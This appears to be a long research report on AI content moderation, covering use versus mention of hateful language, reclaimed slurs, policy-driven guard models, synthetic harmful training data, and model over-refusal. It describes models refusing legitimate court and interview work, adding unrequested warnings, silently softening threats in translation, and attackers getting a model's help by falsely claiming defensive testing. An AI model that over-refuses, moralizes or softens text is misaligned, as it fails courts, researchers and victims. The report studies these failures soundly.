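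The researchers also compared the vocabulary of corrections that GPT-4 labelled correctly with that of corrections it mislabelled. They report that it made more mistakes when a correction contained words such as "vaccine", and fewer when it contained strong words of disagreement such as "lies". However, the paper's formula defines the two groups the other way round, which would reverse the result, so this finding needs checking.

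A better prompt removed many of the errors. It defined the difference between using and mentioning harmful language, stated that mentioning hateful or false language doesn't make a text hateful or false, gave examples, and asked the model to reason step by step. The share of replies to hate that GPT-4 labelled as hate speech fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, and the share of corrections it labelled as misinformation fell from 10.2 to 4.2 percent. GPT-4 also detected slightly less of the harmful content, with detection falling from 80.0 to 77.6 percent of the hateful statements and from 92.0 to 89.6 percent of the false claims.

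This prompt both explained the distinction and told GPT-4 how to treat mentions. GPT-4 may have already understood the distinction to some extent and needed to be told that a mention should not count as a violation, though the gain for a moderator is the same either way.

### Do newer models do better?

No test has repeated this comparison on current leading models, but Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested a closely related skill in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to apply three rules separately to the same texts. The first rule covers offensive wording. The second covers an author's harmful intention and exempts quotation, criticism and reporting. The third covers usable detail, such as a method or a series of steps.

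The second and third rules roughly match the difference between expressive harm and information hazards. For example, a question about how to get away with murder shows a harmful intention but contains no instructions. Llama 3.1, an older model in the test, labeled the question as breaking both rules.

GPT-5.2 made similar mistakes. Where the two rules required different answers, it got both answers right between 17 and 53 percent of the time, depending on the collection of texts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the range was 7 to 47 percent. Choosing each answer at random would give 25 percent. Models that confuse the two rules could allow harmful instructions because the author condemns them, or block a hostile question as if it gave instructions.

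Zhang and colleagues also report that models overreact to offensive wording, including quoted words, but their evidence on quotation is weaker than this suggests. Their first rule, on wording, exempts quoted words unless they are severe or dominant, yet they set the correct labels for it using only a score for how offensive the wording is. A separate score covers quotation and neutral reporting, but they used it only for the rule on intention. GPT-4.1 produced all the scores. Five people checked the resulting labels on 200 texts, and their majority view matched 82 percent of the labels for wording, 84 percent for intention and 98 percent for usable detail.

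Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) isolated quotation more carefully in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*. They wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One sentence in each pair reports that someone called a woman a slur, and the other says that doing so is wrong. A model gets credit only if it labels the first as misogynistic and the second as acceptable, so a filter that reacts to the slur alone would fail every pair.

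They trained five simple classifiers, none of them a large language model. The best one classified 82 percent of the slur pairs correctly when trained and tested only on such pairs. It accepted the condemnations but missed about a fifth of the sentences labelled misogynistic. On a broader test that also included misogyny without slurs, the best classifier wrongly flagged nearly a third of the condemnations.

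Some of these labels are questionable. A sentence that reports an insult without condemning it is also a mention, and the woman herself could write it. Yadav and Bhardwaj count it as misogynistic because they treat repeating an insult without condemning it as use. A platform that adopted the same rule would remove plain reports of abuse, including the police report in the earlier example.

A leading language model labelled every sentence in the test correctly, but it had helped create the test and had seen its design, so the researchers describe its score as an optimistic upper limit.

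### Reclaimed slurs

The use–mention distinction doesn't separate reclaimed slurs from contemptuous ones. Members of a group use reclaimed slurs among themselves to express pride or affection, but these are still uses, so a rule that allowed every mention and blocked every use would block them too.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four guard models and four general models, mostly from 2024, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. The posts and labels came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), in which at least five members of the relevant community assessed each post. *IYKYK* also cites surveys in which Black and trans users were more likely to lose posts or accounts for discussing identity or justice.

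None of the models agreed reliably with the community. Across all three slurs, agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it was lowest for the racial slur. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, and the guard model WildGuard flagged every one of them.

The comparison is partly unfair to WildGuard, because its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The community members also had more information, since they judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group. Posts often don't include that information, so a model given only the text may be unable to determine it, just as it can't determine from a specification who owns the server in the nightly copying program.

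Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. This brought GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the guard models closer to the community's view, but made Llama 3.1 and another general model worse. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, improved the most after the researchers told it that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The researchers attribute the improvement to this general drop in its estimates. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that ShieldGemma may also have separated the two slightly better. However, it became more likely to miss real abuse.

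### Writing the distinction into a policy

Most guard models learn fixed categories during training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that instead take a policy as input along with the content, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, developers can write their own policy and change it without retraining the models.

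A platform could use such a classifier to encode the use–mention distinction for expressive harm while ignoring it for instructions. The policy would ask two separate questions, and a "yes" to either would count as a violation:

| Text | Does the author express contempt or make a threat? | Does it contain usable instructions for serious harm? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slur aimed at a neighbour | Yes | No | Violation |
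| The same slur in a post condemning it | No | No | Allowed |
| A threat copied into a police report | No | No | Allowed |
| A propaganda poster in a history lesson | No | No | Allowed |
| Weapons instructions quoted in full in an article condemning them | No | Yes | Violation |

Asking the questions separately may also make the classifier more accurate. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, found that gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when given rules one at a time than when given a whole policy.

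A classifier can only enforce distinctions that are in its policy. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) gives models two hate speech policies. One allows slurs used without dehumanizing intent, while the other requires the model to remove slurs "regardless of intent" and to remove a text when in doubt. Under the second policy, a classifier that follows its instructions perfectly would delete the woman's complaint about being called a slur.

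OpenAI's own tests suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard applies policies fairly well for its size. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often models labeled a text correctly under all of several policies at once. The larger model did so for 46.3 percent of texts, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5 percent for the open model it was based on. A model can score this low and still get most individual decisions right. With ten policies, for example, a model that was right 93 percent of the time on each would get all ten right for only about 48 percent of texts, if its errors were independent.

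On a public moderation test from 2022, both versions scored 82.9 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes false alarms as well as missed violations, while GPT-5 Thinking scored 79.8 percent. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot requests, GPT-5 Thinking did slightly better than both.

The smaller version did less well on *SafePro* (2026), which tests whether models detect unsafe instructions in professional work. With a policy written for the test, it detected 50.5 percent of them. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with fixed categories, detected 10.9 percent, so a suitable policy seems to help a great deal.

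These results don't show how well gpt-oss-safeguard handles quotation or counterspeech. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. So a moderator who reads that the model removed a post for "using a slur" should check whether the post's author used the word or quoted it.

A platform could test this by giving its classifier two texts containing the same slur, one that uses it as an insult and one that condemns it. The classifier should remove only the insult under a policy that allows quoted slurs, and both texts under a policy that bans slurs in any context. The platform could also test a full set of quoted dangerous instructions, with and without a condemnation, to see whether the classifier wrongly exempts information that is harmful even when quoted.

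## Should a model write harmful examples for classifiers and safety tests?

Someone has to write the texts that train and test a classifier, and a language model could write thousands of them cheaply. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) uses phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, to show why this is difficult. A security company may want them to train a filter that protects its customers, but a scammer could use the same emails to steal. OpenAI presented this as a conflict between helping a user and preventing harm, and didn't say what the model should do.

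A model can't check who is asking, so the answer should depend mainly on how much damage one leaked example could do. By that standard, a model can usually write insults for a classifier, and often phishing emails, but it shouldn't write a working weapons protocol for someone who merely claims to be a researcher.

### How OpenAI's rules treat the phishing emails

In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI let a user's stated purpose change the model's answer to a similar question. It wanted the model to refuse a user who asked for tips for getting away with shoplifting, but to list common shoplifting methods for a user who said they ran a small shop and wanted to know what to watch for. OpenAI accepted that a thief could misuse the list, and called this human misuse rather than AI misbehaviour. A security company could have expected similar treatment, although a finished phishing email is more useful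 to a criminal than a list of methods.

The transformation exception doesn't cover the company's request, because the model would be creating the emails. The company could supply real phishing emails and ask for paraphrases, which OpenAI explicitly permits, but training a filter on these would do little to help it detect new scams.

By 2025 OpenAI had ruled out a "good cause" exception for restricted and sensitive content. But a phishing email doesn't fit either class well, because it is neither instructions for doing something illicit nor erotica, gore, extremist propaganda or hate speech. The rule against facilitating illicit behaviour is more relevant. Under that rule, the model should refuse a user who reveals an illicit purpose and assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear. OpenAI also leaves scams mainly to measures outside the model, because the harm depends on what people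 do with the text.

On this reading, the model should write the emails for the security company. A stricter reader could reply that a phishing email is a tool for fraud, so writing one facilitates fraud no matter who asks.

The good-cause rule clearly applies to hate speech. A researcher who wants a thousand new hateful posts without commentary is asking for what OpenAI forbids. For ordinary insults, an explicit request overrides OpenAI's default rule against abuse. In one of its examples, the model should mock a computer science professor for being short and balding because he asked it to. A researcher could therefore get a thousand insults about something like slow typing, but not about race or religion.

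OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists changes to the guidance on context, human oversight and style, but none to the rules on harmful content. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi says the new version is similar to the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The phishing request would be a better example, since the company's intent is good but the harm is real.

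### Which harmful texts do researchers need?

Many safety projects need only harmful requests, which are usually much less dangerous than the answers to them.

| Purpose | Harmful text needed |
|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Harmful requests, paired with refusals |
| Red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) | Harmful requests |
| Training a guard model for inputs | Harmful requests and documents |
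| Training a guard model for outputs | Harmful answers |
| Training a phishing filter | Finished phishing emails |

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), an example of the first kind of project, used GPT-4 and Gemini to write 100 requests that a model should refuse in each of five categories, including one for phishing, scams and misinformation. A leaked request for a phishing email wouldn't help a scammer, who could write the same request themselves.

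Synthetic examples can improve a classifier considerably. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 of them raised an earlier moderation model's AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. AUPRC measures how well a classifier finds violations without raising false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI made the examples by filling in blanks in simple sentences. For example, a sentence calling its subject selfish was hateful if the blank named an ethnic group and harmless if it named an object such as a blanket.

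Synthetic text is also useful in languages with few collections of real abuse. *Guardians and Offenders* describes a set of 39,000 toxic Korean instructions and outputs for teaching models to refuse, and toxic prompts in 22 Indian languages for training detectors. Synthetic text also reduces the need to collect abuse aimed at real people.

### Do refusals spoil the data?

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how often current models refuse to write harmful training data. Indirect evidence shows that refusals are common enough to be a nuisance, but suggests they are not the main reason the data is often poor.

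*SynthDetoxM* (2025) is a collection of toxic sentences in several languages, paired with less toxic versions written by models. The models refused often enough that the researchers trained a separate classifier to find and remove the refusals. These models were asked to remove harm, so they might well refuse more often when asked to create it.

Researchers can remove an outright refusal fairly easily because it looks nothing like the text they wanted, but a weakened example is harder to notice. If a model writes a mildly rude post and the researcher labels it as severe hate, a classifier trained on it may learn to flag mild rudeness or fail to recognise worse abuse.

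*ToxiGAN* (2026) reports some evidence of this. The researchers added synthetic text to four collections of real text and trained classifiers on the result. Text from language models improved hate detection less than text from the researchers' own generator did. The researchers suggest that safety training had stopped the language models from writing truly toxic examples, even with tailored prompts. This is plausible, but SentiGAN, an older generator that doesn't depend on a safety-trained chatbot, also often produced text less toxic than the original.

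*So let's replace this phrase with insult* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025) gives a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3 and Qwen models, then had them write toxic versions of neutral sentences. Other models trained on these pairs to turn toxic text into neutral text performed up to 30 percent worse than models trained on text written by people. Pletenev and colleagues attribute this to a small, repetitive vocabulary of insults. If so, a model that writes a thousand insults without refusing may still give a researcher only a few dozen different ones.

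The experiment didn't test phishing filters. The problem may be smaller for phishing emails, because a scam depends more on a believable story than on inventive abuse. But a company that trains its filter on a thousand versions of the same fake invoice will have a similar problem.

### What does a stated research purpose prove?

A claim to be a researcher is useful evidence only if honest users make it more often than dishonest ones. The probabilities combine as follows:

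*odds of a scammer, given the claim* = *odds beforehand* × *P*(claim | scammer) / *P*(claim | defender)

Suppose 100 people ask for phishing emails, 90 of them defenders and 10 scammers. If 60 of the defenders and only one of the scammers say they do defensive work, that claim is reassuring because it lowers the chance that the person is a scammer from one in 10 to one in 61.

Now suppose scammers learn that the claim works, and all 10 of them make it. Scammers then make up 10 of the 70 people making the claim, or about 14 percent, which is higher than their share of the whole group. A rule that rewards the claim can therefore destroy its value as evidence. These numbers are invented, and probably nobody outside the AI companies knows the real ones.

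OpenAI uses similar reasoning about political persuasion. In one example, a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the model to give general arguments but not to tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much a false research claim raises compliance. The GTG-1002 attackers succeeded in misusing a model while falsely claiming to do defensive testing, but the case doesn't show how often that claim made the model comply. A direct test would send models the same harmful requests with no explanation, with a stated research purpose, or with an irrelevant remark of similar length. Comparing the last two would show whether the stated purpose mattered or any extra text had the same effect.

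A model can learn more from the details of a request than from its stated purpose. A company training a filter would probably want many kinds of scam, labels for the tricks used, invented company names and links that lead nowhere. A request for one email that imitates a named accountant's actual manager and is addressed to her looks much more like fraud. Invented names and dead links also slightly reduce the harm if the user is lying, though a scammer can replace them.

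### How researchers get harmful text instead

Researchers often avoid the question by using a model that doesn't refuse. Chu and colleagues had an uncensored model write their harmful passages, partly because searching the internet for real ones would have taken too long. They left out child sexual abuse material so that nobody could misuse it. Nearly half of the model's answers were not harmful enough to use, even though it was trained to comply fully.

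Researchers sometimes need such a model for harmless work. In an older example, *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) tried to reduce over-refusal by training a model on 3,335 prompts that contained toxic words but were not harmful. The researchers got the answers from a model without safety training because it rarely refused. Adding this data left Llama 7B less safe than the same training without it. The models are now outdated, but the result shows that generated safety data can itself make a model less safe.

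Other researchers reuse existing text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used harmful web pages to create a very large body of safety training text that puts the material in a new context. They also turned harmful prompts into conversations in which the model refuses. Together with filtering and other measures, this cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, but the result doesn't show how much the rewritten pages contributed. This approach suits refusal training better than phishing detection, because a phishing filter has to learn from emails that still look like scams.

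An AI company can also use its own models internally to write the harmful examples. Anthropic trained its constitutional classifiers, which are guard models based on a written set of rules, on synthetic text from language models. Such a company can decide who may generate the text and where to store it, so it doesn't have to rely on a stranger's account of their purpose. A university or small security firm usually can't do this with a leading model.

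### One leaked insult, email or protocol

Harmful examples differ in what a leaked copy could do and in what a classifier needs to learn from them.

| Text | What one leaked example could do | What a classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| An insult | Hurt someone if a person sends it to them | Wording as varied as real abuse |
| A phishing email | Defraud some of the people who receive it | Emails convincing enough to fool people |
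| A weapons protocol | Help someone kill many people | Typical vocabulary and structure, but probably not details that work |

An insult in a labelled dataset serves as an example, so it does little harm until someone directs it at a person. Almost anyone can also write one without help. Someone running a harassment campaign could use a thousand of them, but could also find them elsewhere without much trouble.

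A phishing attack also needs a sender, a list of addresses and somewhere to collect the stolen passwords. OpenAI's *disrupting malicious uses of ai phishing and scripting support* describes accounts that the company banned for, among other things, producing ready-to-send phishing emails. The company's own assessment is that these users gained speed and more fluent language, but no capabilities beyond well-known public techniques. Even without new techniques, more fluent emails could still claim new victims, because clumsy language is one of the signs that can give a scam away. The size of a phishing dataset also matters, because a thousand different emails are harder to block than a thousand copies of one.

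A single weapons protocol could do more damage than either dataset, and nobody can recall it once it has leaked. It is also less useful for training. A guard model has to recognise weapons instructions but doesn't have to judge whether they would work, so accurate quantities probably add little. Realism is more useful in phishing examples, but the convincing emails that best train a filter are also the ones a scammer would want.

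### Permit, refuse or verify?

The case for permitting the emails is that defenders need them and, as with attack code, a refusal does little to stop criminals who can get similar results from an uncensored model. An uncensored model may even be the better source for some filters, because a filter should learn from emails like those attackers actually send.

The case for refusing is that the model would be creating a finished tool for a crime based on a claim anyone can make. Researchers can often use real phishing emails instead. The case becomes stronger as the request moves from a few generic emails to hundreds aimed at one bank's customers, and it is decisive for weapons protocols.

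Verification moves the decision from the model to people who can check an organisation's identity and hold it to conditions. It makes most sense for large sets of convincing phishing emails, which have real benefits but could do serious damage if given to someone lying about their purpose. But it can exclude students and small organisations, and a verified customer can still have the data stolen. For ordinary insults, checking identities would take more effort than the risk justifies.

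Sometimes a developer can share a classifier without sharing the examples. Releasebot reports that in November 2026 OpenAI offered approved organisations a free classifier that helps trained reviewers find images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones. The organisations can use it without assembling illegal images. A security company could use a ready-made phishing filter in the same way, unless its customers receive scams the filter's developer has never seen.

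## What legitimate work do models refuse or distort?

Models refuse or distort some work that courts, researchers and moderators need done, but published measurements cover only a few kinds of it. Two of five open models refused between 6 and 15 percent of requests to translate or summarize the most severe passages from Swiss criminal rulings. Another refused almost none but added a warning to a quarter of its translations. Researchers have paid less attention to softened wording, although it can do more damage than a refusal.

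### Professions that handle harmful text

| Work | Typical material | Cost of a refusal | Cost of a softened version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Abusive posts in many languages | Posts stay up unchecked | A violation looks acceptable |
| Court interpreting | Threats and descriptions of abuse | The case is delayed | The court weighs words that nobody said |
| Asylum interpreting | Accounts of torture or rape | The applicant waits for another interpreter | Persecution looks less serious, or the account seems to contradict an earlier one |
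| Journalism | Extremist statements and leaked messages | The story runs late or without the source | Readers get a false quotation |
| Human-rights documentation | Witness statements about attacks | Incidents go unrecorded | The record lacks details that would identify a crime |
| Threat intelligence (tracking attackers and their methods) | Posts from criminal forums | Defenders get the warning late | A planned attack looks like idle talk |
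| History | Propaganda, orders and diaries | Sources remain unread | A regime sounds milder than it was |
| Medicine | Patients' accounts of self-harm or abuse | A clinician lacks information | A patient in danger looks safe |

### Four ways to fail

A model can fail these people in four ways:

- **Outright refusal:** the model does not do the task.
- **Silent softening:** the model produces a complete, fluent text that is milder than the original, and doesn't say so.
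- **Omission:** the model leaves out passages.
- **Added moralizing:** the model does the task but adds a warning or judgment that nobody asked for.

A witness in a trial might receive a message in Portuguese that means "Testify on Monday and you'll bury your son." A model might translate it as "If you testify on Monday, there could be consequences for your family." A police officer who can't read Portuguese might take this to mean embarrassment or trouble over money, and decide that the son needs no protection. If the model had refused, the officer would have called an interpreter, but nothing in the English sentence looks like a mistake.

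The officer might notice an omission if the translation was much shorter than the message. Moralizing is easier to notice, but it can be harmful in a system that stores the model's answers automatically, because the warning becomes part of the record.

A softened translation can be more useful than a refusal to a clerk who reads both languages, because correcting a softened sentence is quicker than translating a whole page. Softening is most dangerous for people who can't read the original, which is often the case in asylum interviews and moderation.

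The failures can also overlap. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) gives examples of Claude 3.5, now outdated, refusing to translate text it judged offensive. The model also declined to translate song lyrics because of copyright and offered a summary in German instead.

### Translating and summarizing criminal rulings

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers to draft translations and short summaries. Its staff already know the languages involved, but the models' refusals and warnings hinder their work. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* that staff find the warnings distracting and may see them as attempts to influence how they judge a case.

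The researchers searched more than 15,000 public rulings for long paragraphs containing obscene, sexual or violent words, and found 648. Three language models compared these paragraphs in pairs, and the researchers kept the 100 ranked most severe. Eighty-nine fell into a category for sexual content and minors, and the other 11 described physical violence. The researchers had the passages translated so that each was available in German, French, Italian and English, then used them to build 5,200 requests. They sent each request to five models three times.

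The table shows the percentage of answers that refused or added a warning.

| Model | Refused to summarize | Refused to translate | Warning added to summary | Warning added to translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20B) | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 |
| Apertus (70B) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

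Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and the other four models are more recent. Gemma 4 adds a warning to about one in four of its translations, which a clerk would have to remove. It would still score almost as high as Qwen3 on a test that counted only refusals.

The two models that often refused were more willing to translate than to summarize, the reverse of what Fu and colleagues found with Llama 2 in 2023. OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors even when a model is only translating or summarizing text it was given, which might explain some of the refusals by gpt-oss. If so, the model applied the ban to a court's account of a crime against a child.

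The language of the output made a large difference. Llama refused 13.6 percent of translations into French but 1.9 percent into German. Gemma added warnings to 41.2 percent of translations into English and 20 to 24 percent into the other languages. Giving the instruction in the language of the passage rather than that of the output multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for gpt-oss. About a quarter of the variation in outcomes was due to chance, so a model may refuse a request and then translate it when the same request is sent again.

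In the full set of 648 passages, refusals and warnings on summaries were concentrated in the most severe hundred or so and were rare in the rest, so these figures don't describe the court's ordinary work. Wuhrmann and colleagues used language models to label the answers and did not check the labels against human experts. Labels from different models agreed almost perfectly on refusals but less closely on warnings.

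Telling Llama in a single sentence that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals on requests it tended to refuse or add warnings to. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal eliminated its refusals on these documents, but made the model much more vulnerable to harmful requests.

### Interviews with survivors of gun violence

Refusals were much more common when Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, 2026) asked models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They used two small Llama models from 2024, so the results are dated, but few other studies have tested models on victims' testimony. Across 118 experiments with different prompts and ways of dividing the interviews, the models refused an average of 44 percent of requests.

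The models most often objected that the accounts were too graphic, even though the researchers had explained their purpose. In some answers, the models declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", a phrase that misdescribes a man's account of being shot. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, two subjects the interviews were meant to explore. Explicit language and African American English, especially one reclaimed slur, almost guaranteed a refusal.

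Zhu and colleagues call the result "narrative erasure" and report that the models ignored up to 65 percent of some men's experiences. A researcher who checked only the list of themes could miss this, because the best experiments still matched every main theme that human coders had found. The share of refused requests also had almost no relation to how well an experiment scored.

In most experiments, the researchers split the interviews into passages of about a paragraph to suit their computers. A single paragraph about a shooting gives a model less context than the whole interview, so the splitting may have increased refusals. Larger or newer models might also do much better.

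### Rewriting, moderating and annotating abuse

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* asked nine models, most of them from 2024, to remove the toxicity from hateful English posts. The failure rate ranged from 2.7 percent to 32.5 percent, depending on the model and the collection of posts. These rates include moralizing, which the researchers counted as partial refusal, so we can't tell how often a model failed to rewrite the post at all.

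They also compared each target group's share of the refused posts with its share of all the posts:

*bias ratio* = *share of refused posts* / *share of all posts*

A ratio above 1 means that models refused posts about the group disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. A platform that used these models to clean up comments would tend to leave a larger share of abuse about nationality untreated than of abuse about gender.

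The failure rate fell from 11.78 to 1.09 percent when the English posts were translated into Chinese, detoxified in Chinese and translated back. The hateful meaning was supposed to be the same in both languages, so the models' caution must have depended partly on the language.

In *Translate, then Detect*, extra translation training made Llama 3.1 refuse less, but it improved the detection of toxic posts in only 11 of the 17 languages. The gains were mostly in languages with plenty of text online. In languages with little online text, moderators might get more translations but make less accurate decisions.

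Models also refuse to annotate text. In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), Llama 2 refused to rate 4.97 percent of a set of translations because the original social media posts contained swear words. Most of the writers were expressing anger about an event, not attacking anyone.

The researchers excluded these cases from the model's score. Tsirtsis and colleagues similarly removed refused edits from their analysis of political posts. This is a reasonable way to keep refusal messages out of the data, but models don't refuse at random. If they refuse to edit the harshest posts most often, the remaining sample will be milder than the discussion it should represent.

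Even counting refusals is difficult. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals in defensive security work, counted them with a program that searches for stock phrases. The program agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time and found more refusals than people did.

### How much do models soften?

In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurement of how models soften text without saying so. They collected 23,347 sentences from the web containing slurs, vulgar words and other sensitive expressions, and asked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone. It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, about 0.3 percent.

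By that measure, the model performed almost perfectly. Ten native English speakers with experience in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale (formal, informal, derogatory, taboo), without knowing which was which. Paraphrases were on average 0.87 of a level milder than the originals for derogatory sentences and 1.7 levels milder for taboo ones. In one example, a sentence that began by addressing someone with a homophobic slur became "Hello, individual", so a moderator who saw only the paraphrase would find no insult in it.

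Some of this drop may come from the scale itself, because a sentence rated at the highest level can only stay there or move down. Paraphrases of formal sentences moved slightly the other way, by 0.16 of a level. But a drop of 1.7 levels is probably too large for the scale alone to explain. A stronger reservation is that paraphrasing gives a model more freedom than translation does. A person asked to reword a sentence might also avoid a slur, but a court translator shouldn't.

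Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, found softening in translation too. They tested models from 2024 on social media posts, and Gemma 2 tended to replace swear words with milder ones. For example, it translated a vulgar French complaint about being woken up as "a rough awakening". When told to preserve profanity, it produced a suitably rude translation.

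An automatic quality measure gave the two versions nearly the same score, 72.7 and 73.0 out of 100. The example is only one sentence, but it shows how a company that monitors translation quality with such scores could miss softening.

The instruction to preserve profanity also had drawbacks. Llama 3.1 refused up to 3 percent of requests without the instruction and up to 8 percent when it was combined with other style rules. Gemma sometimes added swear words that weren't in the original. Nishimwe and colleagues also describe a model changing a joke about having "killed myself" after a boring football match to "harmed myself". The milder verb makes an obvious exaggeration sound more like a real report of self-harm.

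Models sometimes preserve vulgarity in translation or add it. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), an English exclamation became an equally vulgar one in Polish, and a neutral phrase about having sex became a coarse one. These examples don't show how often either happens. A coarser translation could also mislead a court, for instance by making a defendant sound more contemptuous than he was.

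Little data exists on softening. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure it in the Swiss rulings, but dropped the results because the models they used as evaluators didn't label it consistently. Nobody seems to have published a rate for how often current leading models soften threats or testimony in translation, or studied the problem in asylum interviews, human-rights records or medical notes. Omission is also hard to assess, because a missing passage doesn't always mean that a model was avoiding harmful content. In the social media test, for example, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 skipped lists of usernames.

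Bilingual experts could measure softening by rating the severity of originals and translations separately, as the linguists did for paraphrases. They would also need to mark any missing passages, because an overall rating might not reflect the loss of one important sentence.

### What general refusal tests miss

The best-known tests of over-refusal are XSTest and OR-Bench, both from 2024 and now dated. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts written by hand to sound unsafe, and OR-Bench has more than 80,000 generated ones. Wuhrmann and colleagues say that current models have largely solved XSTest. They also point out that both tests use English questions and measure only outright refusals.

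A model could do well on both tests and still refuse to translate a rape victim's statement. XSTest checks whether models answer innocent requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The victim's statement does describe something terrible, and the model has to recognise that translating it is still legitimate.

Developers' recent announcements are encouraging but have similar limits. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates on harmless requests of any recent model. It also reports "very low rates" of over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on requests about its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol while also responding more safely to harmful requests. However, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate security work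 than its predecessor.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. We shouldn't apply such rates to a court or a human-rights archive, because a low average over many subjects can hide a much higher rate on one of them and doesn't measure warnings or softened wording. Gemma 4's results on the Swiss rulings show that a model can refuse almost nothing and still do the work poorly.

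### When a filter blocks the text

A model's own refusal rate also excludes anything blocked by the guard models that filter its inputs and outputs. A company can therefore truthfully report that its model rarely refuses while its customers still have trouble getting their work done.

This seems to have happened with Claude Fable 5. Users filed complaints soon after its release, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. One user reported a block in a session whose only input was "hello!". Another reported that the model refused to edit an application security architect's CV, an ordinary editing task involving a legitimate job.

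Anthropic replied that the problem affected under 5 percent of sessions. That figure probably covers all interventions, including justified ones, so the filters probably blocked greetings less often than the headline suggests. The Executive Brief is a minor outlet, and the complaints are users' own accounts, so they show what kinds of errors people reported but not how common each one was. Anthropic has since said that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms.

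Filters have interfered with translation for years. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two now-outdated models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, on a standard collection of sentences. GPT-3.5 returned an empty answer in 0.55 percent of cases and PaLM 2 in 0.12 percent. The sentences that came back empty dealt with subjects such as drugs, killings, explosives and racial stereotypes. One said that an apartment exploded when an official arrived. It was translated into Polish, but translating it into Czech triggered the filter. A news agency translating the same report into both languages could have lost that sentence from the Czech version.

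Blocks can be rare when most of the text is ordinary. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers had a model translate 17,495 texts from African American English into standard American English, and its safety filter blocked ten. Most of the ten contained violent insults or sexual content that mentioned minors. The model also added explanatory notes to five translations, including one about the spelling of a slang term, so an unwanted note isn't always a moral warning.

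People whose work is blocked often can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked it, and the two problems have different remedies. Telling a model that it works for a court can reduce its refusals but may have no effect on a filter that reacts to the document itself.

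## How much harm does a model add by transforming what someone already has?

The harm a model adds depends on what we compare its output with. A translation can add a lot of harm compared with a document its owner can't read, but almost none compared with what a free translation tool would produce. Correcting a harmful document's errors or filling its gaps usually adds more, because fewer alternatives can do that. The grading in several recent studies can't distinguish these cases because it scores how harmful an answer is without accounting for what the user already had.

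### Two baselines

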